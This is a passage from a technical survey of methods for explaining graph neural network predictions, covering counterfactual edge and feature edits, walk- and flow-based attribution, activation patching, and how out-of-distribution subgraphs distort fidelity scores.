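$$L_f = \text{ReLU}\big(0.5 + P(s \mid \text{mask}) - P(\hat y \mid \text{mask})\big),$$
$$L_c = \text{ReLU}\big(0.5 + P(\hat y \mid \text{complement}) - P(s \mid \text{complement})\big).$$

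CF² minimizes the size of the mask plus $\lambda\,(\alpha L_f + (1-\alpha) L_c)$. Tan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.6 and found that any value strictly between 0 and 1 did better than either extreme. One of their tests used 2,301 molecules, selected so that a molecule is mutagenic exactly when it contains nitrobenzene:

| Method | Prediction changes without the explanation | Prediction survives on the explanation alone | Average number of edges |
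|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 72% | 97% | 15.0 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 96% | 7% | 7.7 |
| CF² | 97% | 100% | 15.0 |

The 7% is a reason not to treat a flip as a complete account of the prediction. But CF² no longer looks for the smallest change. It would select both $a$ and $b$ in each toy network, because the capped network's prediction flips only if both are removed, and the threshold network's prediction is preserved only if both are kept. Like NSEG, it therefore misses the difference between the two networks that the smallest flip shows.

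### When deletion is not enough

Deleting nodes or edges can't sensibly flip some predictions. If all the neighbours in the capped network carry 0, the output stays 0 whichever of them we delete, and only adding a neighbour or changing a feature can raise it. Deletion also can't turn a tree into a graph with a cycle.

CF-GNNExplainer can't add edges because it multiplies its mask by the table of existing connections. A missing edge has a 0 in that table, so changing its mask value has no effect and its gradient is always zero. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues, March 2026) removes this obstacle with a method called XPlore. XPlore's adjustable numbers start as the table of connections plus a little noise, and gradient descent can raise or lower any of them. In an idealized version of the search, XPlore adds a missing edge when doing so improves the prediction term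 by more than the penalty $\beta$.

XPlore also multiplies every node feature by an adjustable factor. This makes many more flips possible, although a feature of zero stays zero. For example, if an atom's element is marked by a 1 in that element's feature and a 0 in the others, the search can change a carbon atom's carbon feature to 1.3, but it can't turn the atom into nitrogen because the nitrogen feature stays at zero.

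The researchers trained a GCN on each of 18 datasets and measured validity, the share of graphs for which an explainer finds a flip. XPlore had the highest validity, or tied for it, on 17 of them. A comparison on some of these datasets separates the contributions of the different edits:

| Dataset | Deletions only (CF-GNNExplainer) | Deletions and additions | Edge and feature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
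| Tree-Cycles | 50.0% | 99.7% | 100% |
| MUTAG (molecules) | 10.1% | 45.7% | 67.6% |
| BBBP (molecules) | 22.3% | 38.9% | 79.8% |
| PROTEINS | 16.4% | 17.1% | 65.4% |
| AIDS (molecules) | 0.1% | 0.3% | 30.3% |

Additions are what matters on Tree-Cycles, while on PROTEINS and AIDS nearly all of the gain comes from features.

XPlore's edits are often larger than the original graph. On Tree-Cycles, it changed on average 2.7 times as many structural elements as the graph contained, although adding one edge is enough to put a cycle in a tree. On three other datasets the ratio was above 6. De Sanctis and colleagues prove an upper bound on the size of the edit, but only for a version with fractional edges, and the bound doesn't rule out a much smaller edit that also flips the prediction. They also argue that a larger edit is acceptable if standard graph-embedding methods produce similar vectors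 for the new graph and the old one. That may be a reasonable goal, but it's different from finding the smallest change.

### How small the edits could have been

Two studies from one research group allow edit sizes to be checked against an exhaustive search of small edits. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, June 2026) introduced the group's own method, DR-CFGNN, and tested it on graph-classification data. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, September 2026) compared explainers on the same data.

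DR-CFGNN handles edge deletion and addition separately. SubgraphX first finds a subgraph that supports the original prediction, and DR-CFGNN deletes at most a few of its edges. A second network, trained to tell real edges from absent ones in other graphs of the dataset, then estimates how likely each missing edge is. DR-CFGNN adds combinations of the likely edges and runs the original network on each resulting graph to check whether the predicted class has changed. Users can choose the class they want to reach and mark certain edges as impossible during training.

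The table gives the validity of each explainer and the average number of edge edits in the flips it found. BA-2Motifs contains synthetic graphs with either a five-node cycle or a five-node house, BBBP contains molecules, some of which cross the blood–brain barrier, and the Twitter graphs represent sentences. The graphs have 20 to 25 edges on average.

| Explainer | BA-2Motifs | BBBP | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
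| Exhaustive search (up to 2 deletions and 2 additions) | 100%, 1.0 edits | 65%, 1.6 | 44%, 1.4 |
| GCFExplainer (random walks across many graphs) | 100%, 4.3 | 100%, 16.8 | 100%, 18.3 |
| CF² (deletions only) | 79%, 5.1 | 22%, 2.1 | 1%, 1.6 |
| D4Explainer (diffusion model) | 88%, 36.7 | 90%, 10.5 | 82%, 8.2 |
| RSGG-CE (adversarially trained generator) | 96%, 8.5 | 34%, 4.7 | 38%, 7.9 |
| GIST (style transfer) | 57%, 29.6 | 38%, 28.0 | 79%, 32.4 |
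| DR-CFGNN (basic version) | 87%, 1.5 | 81%, 3.0 | 42%, 4.5 |

One edit was enough to flip the prediction for every graph in BA-2Motifs, yet D4Explainer averaged almost 37, more than the number of edges in a typical graph. DR-CFGNN came closest to the true minimum. On the real data, the exhaustive search often ran out of time, so a small change might still flip a prediction where the search found none. The averages also cover different graphs for each method. CF² appears to need few edits on the Twitter data because it succeeded on only 1% of the graphs, presumably the easiest.

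Adding edges seems to matter less when the target is a node. In the September study, CF-GNNExplainer flipped every test node on BA-Shapes and on the citation networks Cora and PubMed by deleting an average of 1.1 to 2.7 edges. On Tree-Cycles it flipped only 39%, while D4Explainer, which can also add edges, flipped every node with 1.3 edits. Lucic and colleagues had reported 79% for CF-GNNExplainer on Tree-Cycles and 61% on BA-Shapes, so the rates depend heavily on the trained network and the settings. On Cora, the flips lowered the original class's probability by only 0.14 on average, which suggests that many of these predictions were already near the decision boundary.

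The direction of the flip matters too. On the nitrobenzene molecules, DR-CFGNN flipped every "mutagenic" prediction by deleting just one bond. Villia and colleagues didn't try to flip "non-mutagenic" predictions to "mutagenic", because adding the missing group would generally require new atoms as well as new bonds.

### What a flip proves

A flip proves that the edit changes this network's prediction. Because the edit is an intervention, correlations in the training data can't make this finding false. However, a flip often doesn't show that the network made its original prediction because of the edited edges.

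An added edge was not in the original graph, so it carried no messages when the network made its original prediction. For example, some graphs in BA-2Motifs contain a five-node cycle, and adding any one of the cycle's five missing diagonals turns it into a house. DR-CFGNN flips predictions on such graphs by adding a diagonal. An explanation consisting of that one diagonal includes none of the cycle's five edges. It correctly shows that the prediction depends on the absence of a diagonal, but an explanation consisting of any of the other four diagonals would show the same thing.

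Such an explanation can still be useful. Villia and colleagues imagine a network that predicts drugs A and B are safe together, but would predict a hypersensitivity reaction if A also interacted with drug C. For a patient who already takes C, that is a reason to investigate. The explanation doesn't show that A and C interact, or which known interactions led the network to predict "safe".

Deletions only involve edges already in the graph, but the smallest deletion that flips a prediction may not be unique either. In the threshold network, removing either $a$ or $b$ flips the prediction, so an explainer that returns one smallest edit will leave out the other neighbour. Deleting an edge can also flip a prediction even if that edge carried nothing useful. In the averaging network, deleting $c$ would flip a "negative" prediction to "positive" if the cut-off were 0.8, although $c$'s message is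 zero.

The most awkward cases are edits that exploit a fragile decision boundary. The GCN that De Sanctis and colleagues trained on Tree-Cycles classified every test graph correctly, but CF-GNNExplainer flipped the prediction for half of them, all of them trees that the network reclassified as containing a cycle after losing some edges. It found no flips for graphs that did contain cycles, even though deleting edges could have removed the cycles. The flips accurately describe how the network behaves, but they don't show that it originally recognized the trees because of those edges.

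In the exhaustive search, only 60% of the one-edge flips on BA-2Motifs touched the motif, although the motif alone determines the label. On a variant with a third class for incomplete motifs, 24% did. Lucic and colleagues distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial attacks partly by intent, since attacks are meant to fool the network, but the same edit can serve either purpose. *ATEX-CF* (2026) uses edge additions from adversarial attacks as candidates for explanations, with limits on their number and plausibility.

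Defenders of counterfactual explanations can reply that better constraints, such as requiring robustness, would exclude the fragile flips. *Global Counterfactual Explainer for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes RCExplainer (not the RC-Explainer that adds edges one at a time), which models the network's decision regions and looks for deletions that robustly cross from one region to another. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) reports that RCExplainer's explanations withstand input noise better than CF-GNNExplainer's.

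The June study suggests that robustness is still hard to achieve. Villia and colleagues made small changes to the input that left the original prediction alone, typically affecting one edge or node, and ran the explainers again. Only GCFExplainer, which looks for rules that apply to many graphs at once, reliably found the same change of class across the datasets. The overlap between the edits before and after was at most 0.07 for RSGG-CE, on a scale where 1 means identical, but at least 0.79 for DR-CFGNN. (If a method returns several flips, the score uses the best-matching pair, which favours methods that return many.)

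The other approach is to allow only realistic edits, such as adding only likely edges, as DR-CFGNN does, or only chemically possible bonds. This helps avoid flips caused by out-of-distribution graphs. About 90% of DR-CFGNN's edits on BA-2Motifs touched the motif, though partly because it chooses its deletions from a subgraph that SubgraphX has already selected.

Under either constraint, more than one change may still flip the prediction, and an added edge still played no part in the original computation. Requiring realistic changes can also hide faults in the network by excluding flips that reveal them. For example, the one-edge flips outside the motif show that the BA-2Motifs classifier responds to edges that should be irrelevant.

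## Effects along paths and through single messages

In a network with several layers, a neighbour's features can reach the target by more than one route, so its total effect combines the effects along those routes. We can illustrate this by adding an arc from $a$ to $b$ in the toy network, as if paper $v$ cites $a$ and $b$, and $b$ also cites $a$. The neighbours $a$, $b$ and $c$ again carry 1, 1 and 0, and $v$ starts at 0. The network now has two layers and no cap. In each layer, every node adds the numbers from its incoming arcs to its own number.

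After the first layer, $a$ holds 1, $b$ holds 2, $c$ holds 0 and $v$ holds 2. After the second, $v$ holds $2 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 5$.

A walk is a sequence of nodes with one step per layer, where each step either follows an arc or stays at the same node through a self-loop. Three walks lead from $a$ to $v$: $a \to a \to v$, $a \to v \to v$ and $a \to b \to v$. Each adds 1 to the output. The two walks from $b$, $b \to b \to v$ and $b \to v \to v$, add the other 2.

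The total effect of $a$ is the change in the output when its number goes from 0 to 1 and everything else responds, which is $5 - 2 = 3$. The direct effect is the part carried by the arc from $a$ to $v$. Deleting that arc removes two walks and leaves one, so the output falls from 5 to 3 and the direct effect is 2. The remaining 1 is an indirect effect through the mediator $b$, an intermediate step on some of the routes but not all. A path-specific effect generalizes this to any chosen set of routes. The change in $a$ spreads along those routes, while the other routes behave as if $a$ had its baseline value.

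Deleting an arc removes both the walk that waits at the source node before crossing the arc and the walk that crosses first and then waits at the target. Suppressing the arc's message in only one of the two layers can separate their effects. Several explainers work at this level of detail, although not all of them use interventions.

### Dividing the output among walks

In *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) introduced GNN-LRP, which gives every walk a score. The idea comes from treating the output as a function of the arcs' coefficients $\lambda$. In the toy network, the part of the output that comes from $a$ is

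$$a\,(\lambda_{aa}\lambda_{av} + \lambda_{av}\lambda_{vv} + \lambda_{ab}\lambda_{bv}),$$

with one term for each walk. A network with ReLUs but no constant terms is also a polynomial in the coefficients, at least locally, so its output can be split in the same way.

GNN-LRP works backwards. It starts with the output, 5, and divides it among the messages that formed it in the last layer, which gives 2 to $v$'s own earlier state, 1 to $a$ and 2 to $b$. Then it divides each share among the messages that formed those states. The 2 at $b$ splits into 1 from $b$ and 1 from $a$, so the walk through $b$ gets a score of 1. For a GCN, the general rule for passing relevance $R$ back from entry $k$ of node $K$'s state to entry $j$ of node $J$'s is

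$$R_{jKL\dots} = \sum_{k} \frac{\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,\hat w_{jk}}{\sum_{J,j}\lambda_{JK}\,h_j\,\hat w_{jk}}\,R_{kL\dots}, \qquad \hat w = w + \gamma\max(0, w),$$

where $h_j$ is the entry's value and $w_{jk}$ the layer's weight.

If $\gamma = 0$, this amounts to repeated gradient times input. Schnake and colleagues found that version noisy in deep networks and used a positive $\gamma$, which favours positive contributions. The scores then no longer match the effects of blocking a message, even in a simple sum. Suppose two messages contribute 3 and $-1$ to an output of 2, through weights of 3 and $-1$. Blocking only the first lowers the output by 3, and blocking only the second raises it by 1, but with $\gamma = 1$ their scores are 2.4 and $-0.4$.

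Constant terms cause another mismatch. If $v$'s final update is $\max(s - 4, 0)$ and the sum $s$ is 5, the output is 1. With $\gamma = 0$, each of the five walks that carry a nonzero value still gets a score of 1, so the scores add up to 5, five times the output.

Schnake and colleagues tested GNN-LRP by adding or removing nodes in the order its scores suggested and tracking the output. They used seven networks, including a sentence classifier, two models of molecules and an image classifier treated as a graph network. GNN-LRP performed best in every test except adding nodes in the sentence classifier, where GNNExplainer was slightly ahead, with 20.23 to 20.05. In the pruning test, where a lower score means that removing unimportant nodes disturbed the output less, GNN-LRP scored 2.85 for a GIN on synthetic graphs, compared with 3.05 for GNNExplainer and 4.89 for a random order. Removing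 a node removes every walk through it, so these results support sums of walk scores but provide little evidence about the score of any single walk.

The original algorithm needs a forward and a backward pass for every walk, and the number of walks grows exponentially with depth. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to find only the top few walks in polynomial time. The search is exact for walks between individual entries of the states, but only approximate for walks between nodes. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) presents a related method for scoring whole subgraphs.

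### Blocking arcs one layer at a time

Gui, Yuan and colleagues (2022) call the same objects message flows, and in *FlowX* they score them by intervening. Their motivating example is a traffic jam at an intersection. An engineer planning an overpass needs to know which way the cars turn, and highlighting the roads in and out doesn't show this.

It is impossible to remove one flow by itself, because the smallest unit that can be blocked is an arc in one layer, and blocking it stops every flow that uses it. FlowX therefore blocks the arcs of all the layers one at a time in random order. After each block, it records the change in the output and divides it equally among the flows that have just stopped. It repeats this for about 50 random orders and combines the results into an approximate Shapley value for each flow.

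The equal division gives credit to flows that carry nothing. Blocking $v$'s self-loop in the second layer before anything else stops four flows, from $a$, $b$, $c$ and $v$ itself, and lowers the output by 2. Each flow gets 1/2, although only two of them carried anything. The table shows the error that remains after averaging over all possible orders, counting only flows that end at $v$.

| Walk or flow to $v$ | GNN-LRP | FlowX, average share |
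|---|---|---|
| $a$ waits, then crosses | 1 | 1 |
| $a$ crosses, then waits | 1 | 0.8 |
| $a$ through $b$ | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ waits, then crosses | 1 | 1 |
| $b$ crosses, then waits | 1 | 0.8 |
| $c$ waits, then crosses | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ crosses, then waits | 0 | 0.2 |
| $v$ waits twice | 0 | 0.2 |

True Shapley values for the flows would match the GNN-LRP column here, because the network is linear.

FlowX can then adjust its scores by training. It records the point in the order at which each share arose and learns a weight for each point. The "necessary" version is trained so that blocking the top-ranked arcs changes the prediction, and the "sufficient" version so that keeping them preserves it. On nine datasets, the necessary version changed GIN predictions more than ten other explainers did. The sufficient version also led on most of the datasets, though RC-Explainer beat it on sentences, where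 one or two words are often enough to preserve the prediction. Each version thus did well on the quantity it was trained for. The comparison converted every explanation into edge scores, so it doesn't test the flows.

In one experiment, Gui and colleagues built road maps with 20 intersections and 19 roads, where the label depends on whether more bicycle flows or car flows cross the busiest intersection. They measured the smallest fraction of flows an explainer had to select to cover all the true ones, and compared this with the fraction of edges that other explainers needed. Flow-based methods needed smaller fractions. But if messages run both ways and nodes have self-loops, such a map has more than 480 three-layer flows and only 19 roads, so a few true flows are bound to be a smaller fraction of the total.

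A more convincing comparison is between two masks trained with the same objective. One has a weight for each flow, and the other, GNNExplainer's, has a weight for each edge. The flow mask was clearly better at finding necessary parts on seven of the nine datasets and at finding sufficient parts on six.

### Learning which messages are superfluous

GraphMask, introduced by Schlichtkrull and colleagues, either keeps each message in each layer or replaces it with a learned constant. A small network selects which messages to keep, using each message and the states of its two endpoints as input. It is trained to keep as few messages as possible while holding the change in the output within a set limit. To explain a new graph, GraphMask runs the original network once to get the states, selects the messages to drop, and runs the network again with those messages replaced. If the prediction stays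 the same, the dropped messages were jointly unnecessary for it.

The decision network learns from many graphs and is not given the final prediction. This is meant to prevent what Schlichtkrull and colleagues call hindsight bias, in which a search on one example finds a small set of edges that happens to give the right answer. They demonstrated the problem with star-shaped graphs whose edges have colours. A one-layer network determined with perfect accuracy whether one given colour was more common than another. This task requires counting every edge of both colours, so those edges are the correct explanation.

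| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the largest removable set | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each graph separately | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Precision is the percentage of selected edges that are correct, recall is the percentage of correct edges selected, and F1 combines the two. GNNExplainer keeps a single edge of the more common colour, because one edge of that colour and none of the other still gives the right answer. That edge is sufficient for the prediction, but it is a poor explanation of a network that works by counting.

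They then applied GraphMask to a three-layer network that answers questions by linking mentions of names across documents. GraphMask kept 27% of the messages, and accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points. About half of the kept messages were in the first layer. When they fitted GraphMask to each example separately, only 0.4% of the kept messages were in the first layer and 91% were in the last. Dropping whole layers showed that the first result was closer to the truth, since accuracy fell by 26 points without the first layer and by 7 without the last.

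GNN-LRP decomposes one fixed computation, FlowX blocks arcs and divides the resulting changes, and GraphMask searches for a large set of messages that it can replace at once. None of them measures the effect of changing a single message's content.

### Replacing a message with its value from another run

Activation patching is a standard experiment for testing such effects in language models. Researchers run the model on one input and save its internal values. Then they run it on a second input, replace one value with its saved counterpart, and let the rest of the computation proceed (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). For example, a value from "The Louvre is in" can replace the corresponding one in a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that value carried information about the landmark.

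Path patching is more selective. The replacement reaches only one later component, and all the others receive the original value. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes the effect of a connection as the output of the normal run minus the output with a reference value on that connection. Translated to message passing, the connection is the message from $u$ to $v$ in layer $k$, and its effect is

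$$y(G) - y\big(G;\ m_{uv}^{(k)} \leftarrow m_{uv}^{(k)}(G')\big).$$

The simplest choice for $G'$ is the same graph with some features changed, so that every message has a counterpart in $G'$. Message suppression instead replaces a message with zero, and GraphMask replaces it with a learned constant.

In the second layer of the toy network, $b$ sends $v$ a message of 2, of which 1 came from $a$. Suppressing this message lowers the output by 2, which combines the effect of $a$ with that of the message's other source. In a second run, on the graph $G'$ with $a$ set to 0, the same message is 1. Patching that value into the original run lowers the output by 1, which is exactly the effect of $a$ through $b$. In a citation network, the second run could switch off the word "gene" in one paper, and patching would trace the effect of that word through the messages while everything else about the paper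 stayed the same.

### Two routes into one update

In the linear network, the effects along the three walks add up to the total effect. This is no longer true once the walks meet at a nonlinear update, and the result of patching then depends on which run it starts from. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for transformers, where a connection always carries information around the patched component. Graph networks have similar bypasses in self-loops and other arcs.

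Let $m$ be the message from $b$ in the second layer, and $r$ the sum of everything else that enters $v$'s final update $\varphi$. With $a$ at 1, they are $m = 2$ and $r = 3$. With $a$ at 0, they are $m' = 1$ and $r' = 1$. There are two ways to patch the message. "Noising" starts from the run with $a$ at 1 and inserts $m'$, while "denoising" starts from the run with $a$ at 0 and inserts $m$. Their effects are

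$$N = \varphi(r+m) - \varphi(r+m'), \qquad D = \varphi(r'+m) - \varphi(r'+m').$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$N - D = \varphi(r+m) - \varphi(r'+m) - \varphi(r+m') + \varphi(r'+m').$$

This difference is the interaction between the message and its bypass. It has the same form as the interaction between two neighbours, except that both routes now start at $a$. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that denoising gives the path-specific effect through the patched component, and that noising gives this effect plus the interaction. They call the first quantity the pure indirect effect and the second the natural indirect effect. The derivation above does not require a transformer.

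| $v$'s final update | Total effect of $a$ | Noising | Denoising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $\min(s, 3)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| $\max(s - 4, 0)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the cap at 3, a single neighbour's effects along different paths can be redundant with each other. Deleting the arc from $a$ to $v$ leaves a sum of 3, and deleting the arc from $a$ to $b$ leaves 4, so neither deletion changes the output. Setting $a$ to 0 lowers the output to 2.

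The interaction is zero if the update is linear across all four sums. For a smooth update, it equals the average second derivative times the product of the two changes. For example, with $\varphi(s) = s^2$ it is $25 - 9 - 16 + 4 = 4$, which is the second derivative, 2, times the changes of 1 in $m$ and 2 in $r$. Patching between similar inputs should therefore produce smaller interactions, at least where the update is smooth.

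Language models fit this pattern. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared rankings of attention heads by noising and by denoising. When the two inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. In GPT-2 medium, an older model from OpenAI, it fell to 0.15 on a task with less similar inputs, where the model completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with the right name. In GPT-2 small, the head with the largest denoising effect, 2.575, had an interaction of $-2.281$. Noising, the more common method, gave it an effect of only 0.294 and ranked it twelfth.

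Patching several components together adds an interaction for every subset of them. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of the 26 heads known to perform this task lowered the right name's lead by 4.75, but replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, which single patches would not have predicted. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) likewise reports that single-site patching can't generally determine how components combine.

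Vaidvanathan and colleagues don't recommend subtracting the interaction, because ranking heads by denoising alone hides those that matter only when other heads are active. Measuring the interaction for one message takes four runs, but the two unpatched runs can be reused for every message.

### Patching in graph networks so far

A search of the literature up to early December 2026 found very few studies that patch graph networks, and none that explains a prediction by replacing a single message between two nodes with its value from another run. The closest is *MINAR*, by He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), who describe it as the first attempt at automated circuit discovery in graph networks. A circuit is a small part of a model that performs a given task by itself.

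MINAR scores the connections between individual entries of the states. It runs the network on a graph and on a corrupted copy with the same nodes and edges but different features. Then it multiplies the change in each entry by a gradient, which approximates the effect of patching without a separate run for every connection. Every node uses the same weights, so a connection gets one score per node. MINAR averages these scores over nodes and graphs, so opposite effects at two nodes can cancel. The averages show which weights matter for a task, but not which neighbour mattered for a prediction.

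He and colleagues tested MINAR on a two-layer network trained to compute shortest distances from a starting node. MINAR picked out the 10 of the network's 18,240 connections that theory predicts. Those 10 alone gave a test error of 0.0545, compared with 0.0578 for the full network, and removing them raised the error to almost 22,000. In a second network, also trained to predict which nodes are reachable, MINAR revealed a shortcut: the network computed the distance and classified a node as reachable if the distance was small enough. The network's accuracy did not reveal this shortcut, because it classified every test node correctly.

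Other work uses the same terms but addresses different questions. *LLM Enhancers for GNNs* (2025) swaps hidden values between graphs to find where a network stores information such as a neighbour's class. This is patching, but the paper uses it to compare the network with a causal model fixed in advance, not to score neighbours. *Introducing Diminutive Causal Structure into Graph Representation Learning* (2024) uses such swaps to train a network. In *Are Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks Truly Effective for Node Classification?* (2025), the mediators are properties of the input graph and the outcome is accuracy. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does intervene on single edges, but these edges are causal relations between features in the world and carry no messages.

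## When removal produces graphs the model has never seen

Deleting a bond from a molecule usually leaves an atom with fewer bonds than its element normally forms. Other graphs have looser regularities, such as how many edges a typical node has, and deletions can break these too. The result is an out-of-distribution graph, one unlike those in the training data, and training gives little guarantee of how a network will respond to it. If the output changes after a deletion, the network may have been relying on the deleted edges, or the damaged graph may be too strange for it to classify sensibly. The deletion caused the change either way, but it is unclear what the change shows about the network's prediction on the intact graph.

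Both standard fidelity scores have this problem. Fid+ deletes the explanation subgraph and measures how far the probability of the class falls, while Fid− does the same after deleting everything else. Fid− often deletes more of the graph. For example, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, point out that the nitro group in a mutagenic molecule has only two of the molecule's roughly 30 bonds.

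Deleting edges can lower accuracy even when the part of the graph that determines the label stays intact. Amara and colleagues trained a GIN to tell graphs with house motifs from graphs with grid motifs, which it did perfectly. They then deleted edges, starting with those outside the motifs, and accuracy fell while the motifs were still there. When they first fine-tuned the network by training it further on similarly damaged graphs, accuracy no longer fell. The original GIN probably did worse because the damaged graphs were unfamiliar, though it may also have relied on some of the surrounding edges.

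### A house without its tree

In *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) worked with 3,000 synthetic graphs, each a tree with a house, a cycle or a crane attached. Their network correctly classified one of these graphs as "house". When they gave it only the house, the probability of "house" was 0.21. When they gave it a different subgraph, which contained less of the information that identifies a house, the probability was 0.70. A test that scores an explanation by giving the network only that subgraph would therefore rank the worse explanation higher.

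The same problem appeared across the dataset, where the true motif alone scored 0.44 on average, compared with 0.96 for the full graph. The network classified many different bare subgraphs as "cycle", which may be why several explainers got the same score of about 33%. If the classes are equally common, a network that always predicts "cycle" is right for one graph in three.

### Distribution shift as a confounder

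Wu and colleagues describe the problem with a causal diagram:

$$G \rightarrow G_s \leftarrow D, \qquad G_s \rightarrow Y \leftarrow D.$$

Here $G$ is the full graph, $G_s$ the explanation, $Y$ the prediction and $D$ an unobserved variable they call distribution shift. Because $D$ is a confounder, the relation between explanation and prediction mixes the effect of $G_s$ with that of $D$.

The backdoor adjustment that OrphicX uses requires measuring the confounder, which is impossible for $D$. A front-door adjustment uses a mediator instead. The mediator has to carry the whole effect of the cause, and the confounder must not influence it directly. Wu and colleagues create one by completing the explanation into a realistic full graph, $G_s^*$, so that the effect runs $G_s \rightarrow G_s^* \rightarrow Y$. They call the method Deconfounded Subgraph Evaluation (DSE), and its formula is

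$$P(Y \mid do(G_s = g)) = \sum_{g^*} P(g^* \mid g) \sum_{g'} P(Y \mid g^*, g')\,P(g').$$

The outer sum runs over all completions $g^*$ of the explanation $g$, weighted by how likely each is. For each completion, the inner sum averages the prediction over all subgraphs $g'$ that an explainer might have selected, weighted by how common each is.

A variational auto-encoder generates the completions. It encodes each node as a set of partly random numbers and decodes these into a probability for every possible edge. A second network learns to distinguish generated graphs from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic output. In one example, the explanation for a negative film review highlights "weak" and "n't funny". This fragment alone gets a probability of 0.385 for "negative", and the score rises to 0.913 with 50 generated completions.

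Wu and colleagues then ranked six explainers by their scores and compared the result with a reference ranking. For the synthetic graphs and for graphs made from images of digits, the reference was how much of each explanation lay in the motif or the digit. For the film reviews, it came from 70 volunteers who chose the best explanations. The table gives the rank correlations with the reference:

| Dataset | Explanation alone | DSE |
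|---|---|---|
| Synthetic graphs | 0.011 | 0.943 |
| Digits | -0.142 | 0.943 |
| Film reviews | 0.657 | 0.714 |

The first two improvements look impressive, but the digits ranking depends on tiny differences between scores of 10.8% to 12.3%, where guessing among ten digits would give about 10%. On film reviews, the improvement is the smallest possible for six explainers without ties. The reference rankings measure plausibility, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the motifs and digits might not match exactly what the network uses.

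### Nothing confounds the output

The weak point of the diagram is the arrow from $D$ to $Y$. A trained network's output is a fixed function $f$ of the graph it receives. If one person feeds it the bare house because an explainer selected it, and another does so on a whim, both get 0.21. Observing that the input is $g$ and setting it to $g$ therefore give the same answer:

$$P(Y \mid do(G_s = g)) = P(Y \mid G_s = g) = f(g).$$

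The house may well get a low probability because it is unlike the training graphs. This unfamiliarity is a property of the supplied graph, so it is part of that graph's effect on the output and doesn't need to be removed as a separate influence.

The same fact simplifies the DSE formula. The network receives only the completion, so $P(Y \mid g^*, g')$ is just $f(g^*)$, whatever $g'$ was. The weights $P(g')$ add up to 1, and the formula becomes

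$$\sum_{g^*} P(g^* \mid g)\, f(g^*).$$

The inner sum, which made this a front-door adjustment, has disappeared. Wu and colleagues present that sum as the difference between DSE and FIDO, an earlier method for images that fills in the missing region with plausible content. For a deterministic network, the two formulas agree. (The adjustment also requires that any subgraph could lead to any completion, which is impossible if a completion must contain the subgraph it came from.)

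So DSE seems to measure something different from $f(g)$, which is the network's prediction for the bare subgraph. The DSE score is the network's average prediction when the subgraph has realistic surroundings. The two can differ because a network can fail to recognize a house by itself and still recognize one attached to a tree. Most people who ask for an explanation probably care more about the attached house, which is reason enough to use completions even if there is no confounder.

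The best reply draws on an appendix in which Wu and colleagues describe $D$ in more detail, as a combination of the training data, the trained weights and the explainer. The training data shape the weights, which determine the output, and many explainers use the weights to select a subgraph. Across many training runs, explanation and prediction would therefore have common causes. But anyone who explains one finished network holds its weights fixed, and a factor that doesn't vary can't make two other things vary together. The reply also creates a new difficulty, because the adjustment requires that $D$ not influence the completions. If $D$ includes the training data, it does, since the generator also learns from training graphs.

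### How much depends on the generator

The same explanation can score very differently depending on the generator. On the digit graphs, the true digit alone scored 0.41. It scored 0.55 when completed by Wu and colleagues' generator, but only 0.21 when completed by a standard variational graph auto-encoder. The full graphs scored 0.98, so even the better generator was far from restoring the original predictions.

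Wu and colleagues mention as limitations that some of the completed sentences are ungrammatical and that the generator can add edges only between nodes already in the explanation. Their completions may also contain clues to the original class that were never in the explanation, because the encoder reads the full graph along with the explanation, and part of its training encourages it to give graphs of the same class similar representations.

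Even a perfect generator can make an explanation look better than it is. Suppose the explanation in the capped toy network, $y = \min(a+b+c,\,1)$, is $c$ alone, with a value of 0. If completions set $a$ and $b$ to 0 or 1 with equal chances, the average output is 3/4, although $c$ contributed nothing. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' average causal effect gives $c$ a score of −1/8 because it subtracts a baseline of 7/8 from that average.

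### Deleting only a few edges

The Robust Fidelity scores of Zheng and colleagues need no generator. They keep the test graphs close to the originals by deleting each edge only with a certain probability. Let $S$ be the explanation and $C$ its complement, and let $S_{0.1}$ and $C_{0.9}$ be random selections that include each edge with probability 0.1 and 0.9. With $p$ for the probability of the true class, the scores are

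$$\text{Fid}_{0.1,+} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(G) - p(G \setminus S_{0.1})\big], \qquad \text{Fid}_{0.9,-} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(G) - p(S \cup C_{0.9})\big].$$

Each is an average over 50 random selections. A good explanation should have a high first score and a low second one.

For one mutagenic molecule, the ordinary scores misleadingly rank a subgraph chosen to contain no information about the label above the annotated explanation. Fid+ minus Fid− is 0.727 for that subgraph and −0.008 for the annotated explanation. With the robust versions of the scores, the difference is −0.296 for the subgraph and −0.211 for the annotated explanation, which reverses the ranking.

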